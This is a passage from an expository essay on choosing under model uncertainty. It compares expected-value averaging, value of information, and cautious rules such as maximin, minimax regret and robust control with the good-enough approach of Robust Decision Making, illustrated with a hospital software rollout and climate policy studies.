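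Someone who saw this coming would pay up to $3.33 to avoid the announcement, because a red-or-yellow ticket with no later choice is worth $6.67 to them and the flexible ticket only $3.33. A person who maximises expected value never pays to avoid free information that affects nothing else, because they can always ignore it.

Another way out is to make a plan and keep to it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that money already spent will then affect later choices. Suppose the person can pay a fee to add a $10 prize on yellow to a ticket that lets the holder name red or black. The person pays if the fee is $3 and later names red, but declines if it is $4 and later names black. Once the ball is known not to be yellow, the choice between red and black is the same in both cases, except that the person has spent $3 in the first.

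In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi defends people who turn down free information because they expect it to make them abandon the plan they now think best. Ulysses similarly had himself tied to the mast before he heard the sirens. This is a fair defence of such people's good sense, but it implies that the rule makes them guard against their own later choices. The economist Peter Hammond showed that only someone who follows expected utility, and updates probabilities in the standard way, can always carry out the plan that looked best at the start. This matters for hospitals because a pilot followed by a decision on whether to expand is this kind of plan.

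Savage's theorem supports averaging but not the particular weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, because an analyst who gives harm a probability of 0.001 on no evidence can still meet all six conditions. The first condition is also demanding, since people with very little evidence may have no settled preference between two options.

The sure-thing principle is plausible only if the choice of option does not affect which column is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a smoker who sorts possible futures by length of life, although smoking shortens life. Similarly, if a rushed installation in every hospital would cause the harm, "does harm" is a bad column heading. The analysts should replace it with something the choice cannot change, such as "the software fails when staff are short of training".

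### Where the weights come from

Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, argued that people can assign probabilities even when they have no idea which outcome is more likely. Suppose someone knows nothing about whether a champion boxer or a champion wrestler would win a fight between them. This person would bet on the boxer if forced to choose, but would much rather bet on a fair draw with a known one-half chance of winning. The encyclopedia article *Howard Raiffa* gives the reply that the person could toss a coin to decide which fighter to back. The coin has a one-half chance of picking the winner, whoever that is, so this bet is as good as the fair draw. Anyone who would rather back the boxer than toss the coin should therefore prefer the boxer to the fair draw.

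Equal weighting works well for two fighters but badly for a list of models, because the analyst partly chooses how many models are on the list. With a third of the weight on each of the three rollout models, full rollout averages −10 and the pilot 11.7. If an analyst splits the "works well" model into three versions that differ only in how quickly the benefits arrive, and gives each of the five models a fifth of the weight, full rollout averages 34 and the pilot 23, so the recommendation switches from the pilot to full rollout without any new evidence.

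Evidence can do better. In Bayesian model averaging, each model starts with a weight, and the analyst multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to what people then observed:

new weight = (old weight × probability of the evidence under that model) ÷ (the sum of these products over all the models).

The prediction for each option is then the average of the models' predictions, using the new weights. In symbols,

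P(result | option, evidence) = Σ P(result | option, model k, evidence) × P(model k | evidence).

Suppose another hospital group reports a bad first month with the same software. The probability of such a report was 0.1 under "works well", 0.3 under "works weakly" and 0.8 under "does harm". Multiplying these by the previous weights gives 0.07, 0.06 and 0.08, which add up to 0.21. Dividing by that sum gives new weights of 0.33, 0.29 and 0.38. Full rollout now averages −18 and the pilot 10, so one report has reversed the recommendation without the analysts having to declare any model true or false.

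Averaging gives a single answer to a fragile choice, but it hides the disagreement between the models. No model predicts a payoff of 59, and a manager who sees only that average will not know that one model predicts −150. The analysts should therefore report each model's predictions along with the average.

The average also changes smoothly with the weights, even where the recommendation switches. Near the switching point of 0.27, a small error in the weights therefore lowers the average by almost nothing, even if it changes the choice. Larger errors can lower it more. If the evidence supports 0.3 and the analysts use 0.1, they choose full rollout and give up 5.6 on average. If the evidence supports 0.4 instead, they give up 23.

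The method has two weaknesses that more evidence may not fix. If every model on the list is wrong, evidence will shift the weight towards the least wrong of them, which may still be a poor guide to the best option. Evidence also cannot distinguish between models that predict the same observations. For example, a smooth pilot in one hospital cannot show whether faults would spread between hospitals, so the model in which they spread and the model in which they don't would keep the relative weights the analysts first gave them. Isaac (2013) argues for similar reasons that uncertainty about models' predictions is irreducibly subjective, because it involves values as well as facts. Isaac still favours formal analysis, arguing that it makes policy debates clearer.

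### What it would be worth to know

On the expected-value view, fragility is a reason to consider learning more before choosing. Ronald Howard, the engineer who gave decision analysis its name in 1966, put the question in terms of a clairvoyant: how much should a decision maker pay to be told the truth before choosing? The answer is the expected value of perfect information:

value of perfect information = (average payoff if one learns the true model and then chooses) − (average payoff of the best option now).

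With u(a, m) for the payoff of option a under model m, this is

E[max over a of u(a, m)] − max over a of E[u(a, m)].

In the rollout example, the hospitals would choose full rollout if they learned that the software works well or weakly, and no rollout if they learned that it does harm. Before they learn which is true, their expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 74. Full rollout without that information averages 59, so perfect information is worth 15.

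That 15 is also the average regret of full rollout, all of which comes from "does harm". Information is therefore valuable because of the same regret that makes the recommendation fragile, and its value depends on how probable that regret is. If a perfect answer cost 20, the hospitals should go ahead without it.

If the harm model has a probability of 0.3 and the other two models stay in the ratio 7 to 2, the pilot has the highest average, 18.1. With perfect information the hospitals could expect 57.6, so the information is worth about 39. The table gives other values.

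| Probability of harm | Best option | Its average payoff | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Full rollout | 70.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | Full rollout | 59 | 15 |
| 0.2 | Full rollout | 35.8 | 30 |
| 0.27 | Full rollout and pilot level | 19.8 | 40.3 |
| 0.3 | Pilot | 18.1 | 39.4 |
| 0.5 | Pilot | 7.2 | 33.9 |
| 0.7 | No rollout | 0 | 24.7 |

Information is worth most at 0.27, where full rollout and the pilot have equal averages. The choice between them matters least on average there, but each would be far from the best choice under at least one model.

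Usually nobody can learn everything, so analysts also calculate the value of perfect information about one assumption. They suppose that the hospitals learn only that assumption, choose the best average given what they have learned, and remain uncertain about the rest. With x for the assumption,

partial value = E over x of [max over a of E(u(a, m) | x)] − max over a of E[u(a, m)].

Knowing whether the software does harm is worth the full 15, because once harm is ruled out, the best choice is the same whether the software works well or weakly. Knowing only whether it works weakly is worth nothing, because full rollout is best either way. If the software does not work weakly, the weights on the other two models become 0.875 and 0.125, and full rollout still has the best average, 69.

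The value of learning whether one assumption is true can depend on another assumption. Suppose the loss from a harmful full rollout is equally likely to be 50 or 250, which still averages 150. When the probability of harm is 0.1, knowing which loss applies is worth nothing, since full rollout beats the pilot in both cases. At 0.3 it is worth about 12, because full rollout is best if the loss is 50 and the pilot is better if it is 250. The values of learning each fact separately also don't sum to the value of learning both, because once the hospitals know whether the software does harm, the size of the loss no longer affects their choice.

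Wallner, Shapiro and colleagues (2016), in *Cost effectiveness and value of information analyses of islet cell transplantation*, applied the method to a treatment for unstable type 1 diabetes in Alberta, Canada. Surgeons transplant insulin-producing cells, and the patient then takes drugs to prevent rejection. Compared with intensive insulin therapy, a transplant cost about $150,000 for each extra year of life in full health. If the health service is willing to pay up to $100,000 for such a year, it should not fund the transplant, and this decision had only a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong. Perfect information was worth about $51 per patient.

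The researchers then assumed cheaper generic drugs. The cost fell to about $112,000 per healthy year, which was still too high, but the chance that the transplant was good value rose to 28 percent. Perfect information was now worth $6,480 per patient, or $33 million for the 5,140 people in Alberta who might benefit. That was more than a hundred times as much as before, although the recommendation did not change. Wallner and colleagues conclude that analysts should not rely on current data alone to value research when they expect the data to change.

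They also calculated partial values at the point where the two treatments were equally cost-effective. Better information was worth up to $12,267 per patient for costs, $11,401 for the natural course of the disease, and $8,073 for the treatment's effectiveness and safety. A clinical trial would therefore have missed the most valuable information unless it also recorded costs.

Such figures are only as reliable as the uncertainty estimates behind them. Wallner and colleagues lacked data for many of the spreads and had to estimate them, and narrower spreads would have made research look less valuable. In the hospital example, analysts who put the probability of harm at 0.01 will value perfect information at 1.5 and see little reason to look further, even if they chose that probability carelessly. The method also gives only an upper limit on the value of a study, because any real study leaves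 some doubt.

### If the guess is badly wrong

Mogensen and Thorstad describe the main objection to this approach. The option that does best under a guessed probability may do poorly, or even catastrophically, on average under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. Suppose the evidence on the software allows any probability of harm up to 0.6, and the analysts guess 0.1. At 0.6, full rollout would average −57 and the pilot 2. It seems rash to commit every hospital based on a probability that the evidence did not single out.

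Heal and Millner (2015) make a related objection about climate policy. They prefer methods that can use probabilities of different quality without combining them into one distribution. In an ordinary average, a probability from decades of records and a probability from one expert's hunch count in the same way.

Defenders of expected value reply that the payoffs should account for much of this worry. Broome points out that a house fire is unlikely, but bad enough to justify buying a fire extinguisher. Likewise, a policy that will probably turn out best may be the wrong choice because it carries a small chance of disaster. Suppose that one in five harmful full rollouts would end in a loss of 2,000, and the rest in a loss of 150. The overall chance of the larger loss is only 2 percent, but the average loss under "does harm" rises to 520. Full rollout then averages 22, and the pilot, at 29, becomes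 the best option. So the expected-value view can recommend caution, but only if the table includes the possible disaster.

The expected-value view does not always recommend caution. Broome compares the tens of millions of deaths that climate change is likely to cause with the billions that a catastrophe would cause. If the catastrophe has a one in a hundred chance of happening, its expected deaths are also in the tens of millions, so they do not dominate the calculation. They might if we also count the tens of trillions of future people who would never exist, but moral philosophers disagree about whether their absence is bad. Averaging can show that the choice depends on this value judgement, but cannot settle it.

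Some defenders of precaution reject the idea that a small enough chance of any disaster is acceptable, and so reject the last of Savage's conditions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many people who say they would never risk death for $10 would cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

The next reply is that doubt about the guess belongs in the weights. If the analysts think there is a one-in-three chance that the right figure is 0.4 and not 0.1, they should use 0.2, and full rollout is still best. (Critics answer that evidence too thin to fix a probability is also too thin to fix probabilities of probabilities, an argument that comes up again under the good-enough view.)

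Weighing the models is harder when people disagree about them. Suppose some managers say 0.1 and others 0.4. If both camps count equally, the average is 0.25 and full rollout is narrowly best. If the second camp counts for 60 percent, the average is 0.28 and the pilot is best. Savage's conditions are about one person's preferences, so they do not settle how much each camp should count. I think this is the most serious gap in the expected-value view for public decisions, where such disagreement is normal.

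The remaining reply is to separate the best current estimate from how easily new evidence would change it. Suppose one estimate of 0.1 comes from 100 harmful installations out of 1,000 similar ones, and another comes from one out of ten. If four of the next five installations do harm, the first estimate rises only to 0.103, while the second rises to 0.33 and crosses the switching point. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports the two separately, with one scale for how likely a result is and another for confidence in the finding.

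On the expected-value view, the difference between the two estimates affects how much a further study is worth, but not which option is best today. If the hospitals have to choose now and can learn nothing more, they should treat an estimate of 0.1 from ten installations exactly like one from a thousand. Critics of the view find this hard to accept.

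## The cautious view: guard against the worst case or the largest regret

On the cautious view, an estimate of 0.1 from ten installations should count for less than the same estimate from a thousand. If the evidence is thin, the hospitals' choice today should also depend on how badly each option could turn out if the estimate is wrong.

### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a bet that shows the preference behind this view. There are two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in a proportion the player doesn't know. Drawing the winning colour pays $100. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not mind which colour won, but they preferred to draw from the first urn both when red won and when black won. As with the 120-ball urn in the previous section, no probabilities fit both choices.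 Many people preferred the first urn even if it held 49 winning balls instead of 50, so they would accept a slightly lower chance of winning to avoid unknown odds.

Ellsberg's inquiries were informal, but people's choices were deliberate. Many who had accepted Savage's conditions, including Savage himself, stood by their choices after seeing that these violated the conditions.

Later evidence is more mixed. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three states. The participants knew that one state had a probability of a third, but not how the other two-thirds were split. Anyone who disliked the unknown odds could avoid them by buying equal amounts of the two assets that depended on them. On average, people showed only a mild dislike. A model with aversion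 to unknown odds was the better fit for 43 percent of participants, and a model with a single set of probabilities was the better fit for 45 percent. The preference is therefore common but far from universal, and how common it is doesn't show whether it is wise.

Ellsberg anticipated the complaint that caution counts the worst possibilities twice. The reply was that a person may happily back a best guess when betting pennies, yet want to know, when the stakes are high, how much they could expect to lose if the guess is bad. Ellsberg turned this into a rule. With c for one's confidence in the estimate, between 0 and 1, each option scores

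c × (average under the best estimate) + (1 − c) × (lowest average under any reasonable probabilities).

Suppose the hospitals' best estimate of the probability of harm is 0.1, but any value from 0.05 to 0.40 is reasonable, with the other two models still in the ratio 7 to 2. Full rollout averages 59 at the best estimate and −10.7 at the worst, while the pilot averages 29 at the best estimate and 12.7 at the worst. Full rollout scores higher only if c, the weight on the best estimate, is above 0.44. That much confidence might well be justified if the estimate came from a thousand installations, but it might not be if it came from ten.

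### Lowest payoff, largest regret, lowest average

The cautious view has three main rules. The oldest is maximin, from the statistician Abraham Wald: find the lowest payoff each option could have under any plausible model, and choose the option whose lowest payoff is highest. In symbols, with u(a, m) for the payoff of option a under model m,

max over a of [min over m of u(a, m)].

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes Wald's argument that the rule seems sensible when probabilities do not exist or the person choosing does not know them. The rule gives a guarantee that holds whichever model is true.

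Savage's minimax regret uses the regrets from the first section. It picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

min over a of [max over m of (max over b of u(b, m) − u(a, m))].

*Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) describes the minimax-regret choice as uniformly nearest to optimal, because its largest shortfall from the best available option, across all plausible models, is as small as possible. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that minimax regret and maximin, which people sometimes confuse, agree only in special cases. Maximin ignores missed benefits, so the 100 that the hospitals would forgo by rejecting good software does not count against waiting, whereas minimax regret counts it like any other shortfall.

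Neither rule explains Ellsberg's urns. Every ticket there has the same worst result, which is nothing, and Ellsberg noted that the regrets do not separate the tickets either. What explains the choices is a rule that compares averages over a set of probabilities. This is maxmin expected utility, the subject of Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper. For each option, the analyst finds the lowest average under any probability assignment P in the plausible set C, and then chooses the option for which this lowest average is highest:

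max over a of [min over P in C of E_P[u(a, m)]].

To justify the rule, Gilboa and Schmeidler relaxed independence, a standard condition of expected utility. It requires that if A is at least as good as B, then a coin toss between A and C is at least as good as a coin toss between B and C, for any C. Suppose a person thinks a ticket on red and a ticket on black are equally good bets on Ellsberg's second urn. Independence then implies that tossing a coin to choose between the tickets is no better than holding the black one. But because the tickets hedge each other, the coin toss gives exactly a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so someone who dislikes unknown odds has good reason to prefer it.

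Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when C has the same result in every state, since such an option cannot hedge anything. They add a condition, uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. They proved that anyone who meets these and a few routine conditions chooses as if ranking options by their lowest average over some set of probabilities. Like Savage's theorem, theirs leaves open which probabilities to use. The conditions allow a set that runs from 0.09 to 0.11 as well as one that runs from 0 to 1.

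The table applies all three rules to the hospitals.

| Option | Lowest payoff | Largest regret | Lowest average, with the probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollout | −150 | 150 | −10.7 |
| Pilot | −20 | 60 | 12.7 |
| No rollout | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Maximin picks the no-rollout option, and the other two rules pick the pilot. The table gives no rollout a payoff of zero under every model, so maximin would reject any option that could lose anything under even one model.

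In the last column, the choice among the three depends only on the upper end of the range, and it changes at the same switching points as before, 0.27 and 0.63. The managers therefore need to agree on the highest probability of harm they cannot rule out, but no longer on how likely harm is. Ellsberg thought that people could often answer this kind of question more confidently than they could give a best guess, which might change almost hourly with their mood.

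### A penalty instead of a limit

A range has a hard edge. The hospitals give full attention to a probability of harm of 0.40 and none to 0.41. Robust control avoids this. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001), start from a reference model that the decision maker trusts up to a point. They then imagine an opponent who may change its probabilities to make the chosen option look bad, but who pays a penalty that grows with the size of the change. In a standard version, each option scores

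min over Q of [E_Q[u(a, m)] + θ × R(Q, P)],

where P is the reference assignment and Q the altered one. R(Q, P) is the sum over models of q × ln(q ÷ p), a measure of distance that is zero when the two assignments are the same. The number θ sets how costly the changes are. A large θ expresses trust in the reference model and takes the rule back towards the ordinary average, while a θ near zero takes it towards maximin.

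With the reference weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a θ of 100, the opponent raises the probability of harm to 0.52 against full rollout but only to 0.16 against the pilot, because less can be lost in the pilot. Full rollout scores 14 and the pilot 27. Full rollout has the best score if θ is above about 132, the pilot if it is between 9 and 132, and no rollout if it is below 9. To choose θ, the hospitals would have to decide how far to trust their weights, which is hard to express as a number. One common approach is to ask how far the truth could differ from the reference model before the available data would show it.

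Smooth ambiguity aversion lies between averaging and maxmin expected utility. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed it in 2005. It gives a weight w to each probability assignment in the set and scores an option by

Σ w_j × φ(E_j[u(a, m)]),

where E_j is the average under assignment j, and φ is a curve applied to each average before they are combined. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) sets out what the shape of φ implies. A straight line gives expected utility, and a curve that flattens as it rises gives aversion to ambiguity, because a bad average then costs more than an equally good one gains.

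Suppose the managers give equal weight to 0.05 and 0.40 as the probability of harm. Full rollout averages 70.6 at 0.05 and −10.7 at 0.40, and the pilot averages 31.7 and 12.7. If φ is a straight line, full rollout wins by 30 to 22. If φ adds 20 to each average (to avoid negative numbers) and takes the square root, the pilot wins narrowly, with a score of about 6.5 against 6.3 for full rollout and 4.5 for no rollout. Unlike maxmin expected utility, this rule takes some account of the higher averages at 0.05. But it requires weights on the two probabilities, and thin evidence may not support them.

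### Minimax regret applied to 100 climate models

The most thorough recent test of a cautious rule concerns how fast the world should cut carbon dioxide emissions. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 model structures from published parts: five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions, and five ways of turning warming into economic damage. They gave no probabilities to the structures, but within each one they used ordinary probabilities for uncertain numbers such as the strength of the damage.

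For each structure, they found the path of emission cuts with the highest expected welfare, which gave 100 candidate policies. They then ran every policy under every structure, making 10,000 pairs, and calculated each pair's welfare regret.

The policy that minimises the largest regret reaches zero net emissions in 2050 and starts removing carbon dioxide from the air soon afterwards. About 80 percent of the candidates reach zero after 2050, and 30 percent do so only after 2100. Under the chosen policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C in any of the 100 structures. Across all 10,000 pairs of policies and structures, it averages 2.6°C and reaches as high as 5°C. When the researchers instead gave every structure the same probability and maximised average welfare, the resulting path reached zero net emissions nearly thirty years later.

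Minimax regret favours fast cuts here because emitting too much carbon can cause far more regret than emitting too little. Exceeding the best policy's emissions by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon causes, on average, four times as much regret as falling short of them by the same amount. The largest regret from exceeding them by that amount is about fifteen times the largest from falling short.

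Two sets of assumptions explain this difference. The more important is whether warming only reduces output in the year it occurs or also slows economic growth, so that the losses build up. One of the five damage functions, from a 2015 study by Burke and colleagues, includes lasting effects on growth, and most of the highest regrets occur in the 20 structures that use it. The other is the socioeconomic scenario, because a policy designed for a low-emissions future does very badly if emissions turn out high. The discount rate, which sets how much future welfare counts, mattered less. A higher rate generally led to slower cuts, but the robust policy was still strict and the regrets were still unequal. Rennels and colleagues expect that a high enough rate would shrink the inequality.

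Caution may not explain the whole thirty years. The researchers also picked the candidate with the lowest average regret, which also reaches zero emissions in 2050. When the models have equal weights, the candidate with the lowest average regret also has the highest average payoff, as the first section showed. So someone who averaged the models and chose from the same 100 candidates would also have chosen 2050. The slower path was not one of the 100, because the researchers optimised it separately and let it take any feasible shape. Among the 100, switching from averaging to minimax regret brought forward the removal of carbon dioxide after 2050 by several decades, but did not change the date of zero emissions. A fairer comparison would add the slower path to the candidates and calculate its largest regret.

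The analysis also includes five damage functions but only two cost models, which come from the same source and differ only in when removing carbon dioxide becomes possible. It therefore covers far more ways for slow cuts to prove disastrous than for fast cuts. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of cost models. They also assume that nobody changes the policy after learning more, and they leave out climate tipping points, though including these might strengthen their result.

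### One extreme model can decide the choice

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes maximin as intentionally ultra-conservative. Under this rule, the hospitals would reject the software even if the chance of harm were one in a billion and the benefit were a million.

Minimax regret is less one-sided, but an extreme model can still decide the result, even if it has only enough support to be included. Suppose someone adds a fourth model, in which full rollout loses 1,000 and the pilot loses 120. The pilot's largest regret rises to 120, so no rollout, whose largest regret is 100, becomes the choice. If the fourth model instead predicts gains of 400 for full rollout and 160 for the pilot, the largest regrets are 150 for full rollout, 240 for the pilot and 400 for no rollout, so full rollout becomes the choice.

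Defenders can reply that a far-fetched model does not belong in the plausible set, but then the recommendation depends on which models are excluded. Maxmin expected utility offers a better answer because it can use what the hospitals know about probabilities. If they are sure that the disaster has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance, adding it lowers full rollout's worst average by only about 1. Ellsberg made a similar point against using maximin alone, which ignores even well-supported probability judgements.

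Robust control works less well with very unlikely disasters. With a θ of 200 and no disaster, full rollout scores 40 and the pilot 28. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster cuts full rollout's score to 7, because the opponent can make a rare event much more likely without a large penalty.

### An option nobody wants can change the ranking

Suppose a manager proposes a fourth option, to install the software everywhere and dismiss the current scheduling staff. It would gain 200 if the software works well and 20 if it works weakly, but lose 300 if it does harm. The best payoffs in the three columns are then 200, 20 and 0.

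| Option | Works well | Works weakly | Does harm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollout | 100 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Pilot | 160 | 5 | 20 | 160 |
| No rollout | 200 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Rollout with dismissals | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Minimax regret ranks the reckless new option last, but adding it changes the recommendation to the hospitals from the pilot to full rollout, which is riskier. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), which is mainly about infrastructure investment, finds that such reversals are very common under this rule.

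*Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that an option that is never strictly the best under any model cannot change the ranking, so nobody can influence the choice by adding an option that is plainly worse than another. The dismissals can change the ranking because they would be best if the software works well. A defender of the rule can say that they show how much the hospitals could miss out on. That seems a weak reason to prefer full rollout to the pilot, since the difference between those two has not changed. Analysts who use the rule should at least remove the rejected options one at a time and report whether the choice changes.

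Maximin passes this test but fails what TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call bonus invariance, the requirement that adding the same amount to every entry in a column should not change the choice. Suppose the government would pay the hospitals 200 if the software proves harmful, whichever option they chose. The last column becomes 50, 180 and 200, and the lowest payoffs are now 20 for full rollout, 15 for the pilot and 0 for no rollout. Maximin switches from no rollout to full rollout, and so does maxmin expected utility. One can defend the switch as hedging, since an organisation with a cushion can better afford a loss. Minimax regret does not change, because regrets are differences between payoffs in the same column and the payment cancels out.

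### Plans that people abandon later

As the previous section described, a person who dislikes unknown odds can pay for a choice and then not use it. Minimax regret has a similar problem. However, *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* reports that minimax regret performs well for choosing treatments after a randomised trial.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) discusses an awkward case from the economist Jörg Stoye. A trial assigns each patient to an old or a new treatment by tossing a coin. Before it starts, the doctors look for the rule that makes their largest possible regret as small as possible. Under that rule, they subtract half the number of patients on each treatment from its number of successes, and choose the treatment with the larger result. Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients recover on the old treatment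 and 99 of 100 on the new one. The results are 50 and 49, so the doctors choose the old treatment, even though it worked for 55 percent of its patients and the new one worked for 99 percent.

Almost any doctor would abandon the rule here. A doctor who kept to it would have to believe that the true success rates differ by about 2 percentage points, when the trial found a difference of 44 with a standard error of about 2. The example is artificial, because a fair coin would practically never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly. But Lim and Park also simulated randomised trials with 1,000 patients, and the rule still sometimes kept the old treatment when an ordinary statistical test clearly favoured the new one, especially when success rates were close to 0 or 100 percent.

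Their remedy is to apply caution only after the data arrive. The doctors judge in advance how likely each set of results is, decide what they would do in the worst plausible case given each, and average over the results. They will then still want to carry out the plan when the results come in. They need probabilities for the trial results, which they may know from experience, but not for every possible state of the world.

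Maxmin expected utility needs a different fix, which is to require the plausible set to be rectangular. A rectangular set includes every combination of a plausible probability for the next piece of evidence and plausible beliefs after it. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that this makes plans consistent. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that step-by-step planning works for all possible payoffs only if the plausible set has this kind of structure. However, the set may then have to include combinations that nobody finds plausible, which can make the rule more cautious than the evidence warrants. Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives, as *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out, so a set that is rectangular for one sequence of studies may not be for another.

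The hospitals may not run into the problem. Suppose a pilot has a 90% chance of going smoothly if the software is harmless and a 30% chance if it is harmful. After a smooth pilot, the range for the probability of harm falls from 0.05–0.40 to about 0.02–0.18, and maxmin expected utility recommends full rollout. After a rough pilot, the range rises to about 0.27–0.82, and the rule recommends withdrawing the software. The high end of the range is the worst case both before and after the pilot, so the hospitals would carry out their original plan.

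## The good-enough view: choose what works in most plausible futures

Under maximin and minimax regret, one extreme model can decide the choice. The good-enough view avoids this by letting an option fail in a few plausible futures, as long as it meets a set standard in most of them. (A future here is a model with every uncertain number filled in, so one model can produce thousands of futures.)

The choice depends on the standard. In the rollout example, hospitals that require "no loss under any model" would choose no rollout, because the other two options both lose something if the software does harm. If they require "regret of at most 60 under every model", they would choose the pilot, whose largest regret is 60. If they require "a gain of at least 20 under most models", they would choose full rollout, which achieves it under two of the three models, while the pilot achieves it under one.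 The hospitals therefore have to specify what they need before they can apply this view. A law or a budget may set the standard, and people often have one without noticing. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, gives the example of stockbrokers who advertise that they maximise their clients' wealth, when they only need to do better than other brokers.

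### Testing a strategy until it fails

The best-known method of this kind is Robust Decision Making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND around 2000. It starts with a proposed strategy and looks for the futures in which that strategy fails, whereas a conventional analysis starts with probabilities and works towards a recommendation.

1. The people who have to decide list their goals, options and uncertainties, and analysts build a computer model that connects them.
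2. The analysts run each option through the model in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. They look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They revise the strategy to cope with those conditions, or propose a new one.
5. They search for further futures in which the new strategy fails. If they find any that matter, they go back to step 3.

Suppose the hospitals simulate full rollout in 1,000 futures and patients end up worse off in 200 of them. Most of the failures occur when staff get less than two days of training and the hospitals share one patient database. An obvious revision is full rollout with at least two days of training. The analysts then look for futures in which this version fails, perhaps because the training takes nurses off the wards during a flu epidemic. (Many revised strategies are adaptive plans, with later steps that depend on what happens.)

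Lempert and co-authors wrote in 2006 that the method reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs but "does not determine the best strategy" (quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad). For the final choice, its developers recommend preferring the option that does acceptably well across the widest range of futures.

### Scenario discovery

When a model has dozens of inputs, nobody can see by eye what the failures have in common, so scenario discovery uses an algorithm to find out. Bryant (2009) explains in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* that the purpose is to find plausible conditions that lead to unacceptable results, so that decision makers can hedge against them.

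The usual algorithm is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method. It looks for a "box" (a set of limits on a few inputs) that contains many failures and little else. It starts with a box around all the simulated futures. For each input, it tries cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of the range, such as the tenth of the futures with the highest values. The method is called "patient" because these cuts are small. According to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a modelling toolkit, the algorithm keeps the cut that most improves the box and repeats the process on what is left until it reaches a stopping rule.

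Two numbers describe how good a box is:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box.

Suppose the box "less than two days of training and a shared database" contains 180 of the hospitals' 1,000 futures, including 150 of the 200 failures. Its coverage is 75 percent (150 of 200) and its density is 83 percent (150 of 180). Tightening a box usually raises its density and lowers its coverage. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* runs PRIM on 882 simulations, 89 of which are cases of interest. The first box has a density of 100 percent but a coverage of only 51 percent, and it restricts six inputs. Few people could keep such a box in mind while discussing a policy, so analysts also try to limit the number of inputs a box restricts.

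To show what this takes in practice, Helgeson describes a 2007 study of water supply in southern California by David Groves and Robert Lempert. The study tested the strategy that looked best under the state's forecasts of demand. The strategy counted as a failure in any future where one of 23 alternatives beat it on cost by more than a set amount. The model had 16 uncertain inputs, and the researchers ran it with 500 combinations of values. They then chose two groups of futures, called boxes, defined by limits on only three inputs: population growth, the amount of water people would save anyway, and the cost of efficiency measures. The strategy bought too much water in one box and too little in the other.

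Together the boxes had a coverage of 75 percent, so a quarter of the failures were outside both. Their densities were 63 and 61 percent, so the strategy did well enough in almost four out of ten futures inside them. These figures are estimates from a sparse sample, since trying just two values of each of the 16 inputs would take 65,536 runs. The boxes are a good guide to what planners should worry about, but they don't show that the strategy is safe everywhere else. With the boxes, experts only have to judge how likely two simple sets of conditions are, instead of assigning probabilities to all 16 inputs.

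### A carbon tax, a subsidy, or both

The standard demonstration of Robust Decision Making is a study of climate policy by David Robalino and Robert Lempert (2000), which Lempert still uses in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025). Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise low-emission technology. A subsidy is most likely to help if new technology spreads slowly, for instance because buyers know little about it or it becomes cheap only after many people have bought it.

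Robalino and Lempert compared four options: a tax, a subsidy, both, and neither. Their model simulated energy users who chose among technologies with high, medium and low emissions and learned about new ones from experience and from each other. The model had 30 uncertain inputs. They kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced economic growth and the shares of different energy technologies from 1950 to 2000, but this left far more than they could test, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 that were as different from one another as possible. The projections of mid-century emissions from these combinations still differed by up to a factor of ten.

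The researchers measured regret in world economic output. The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two options. The tax alone was better than the combination if technology spread easily and climate damage was low, and the combination was better otherwise. Leaving out the subsidy when the combination was better caused much more regret than adding it when the tax alone was better, so the combination is the more robust choice.

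Robalino and Lempert also drew a chart whose axes are the probability that technology spreads with difficulty and the probability that climate damage is high. Mogensen and Thorstad report that the combination is better if both probabilities are moderate or large. Two ministers who disagree about the probabilities can each find their position on such a chart, and they may discover that both positions favour the same policy.

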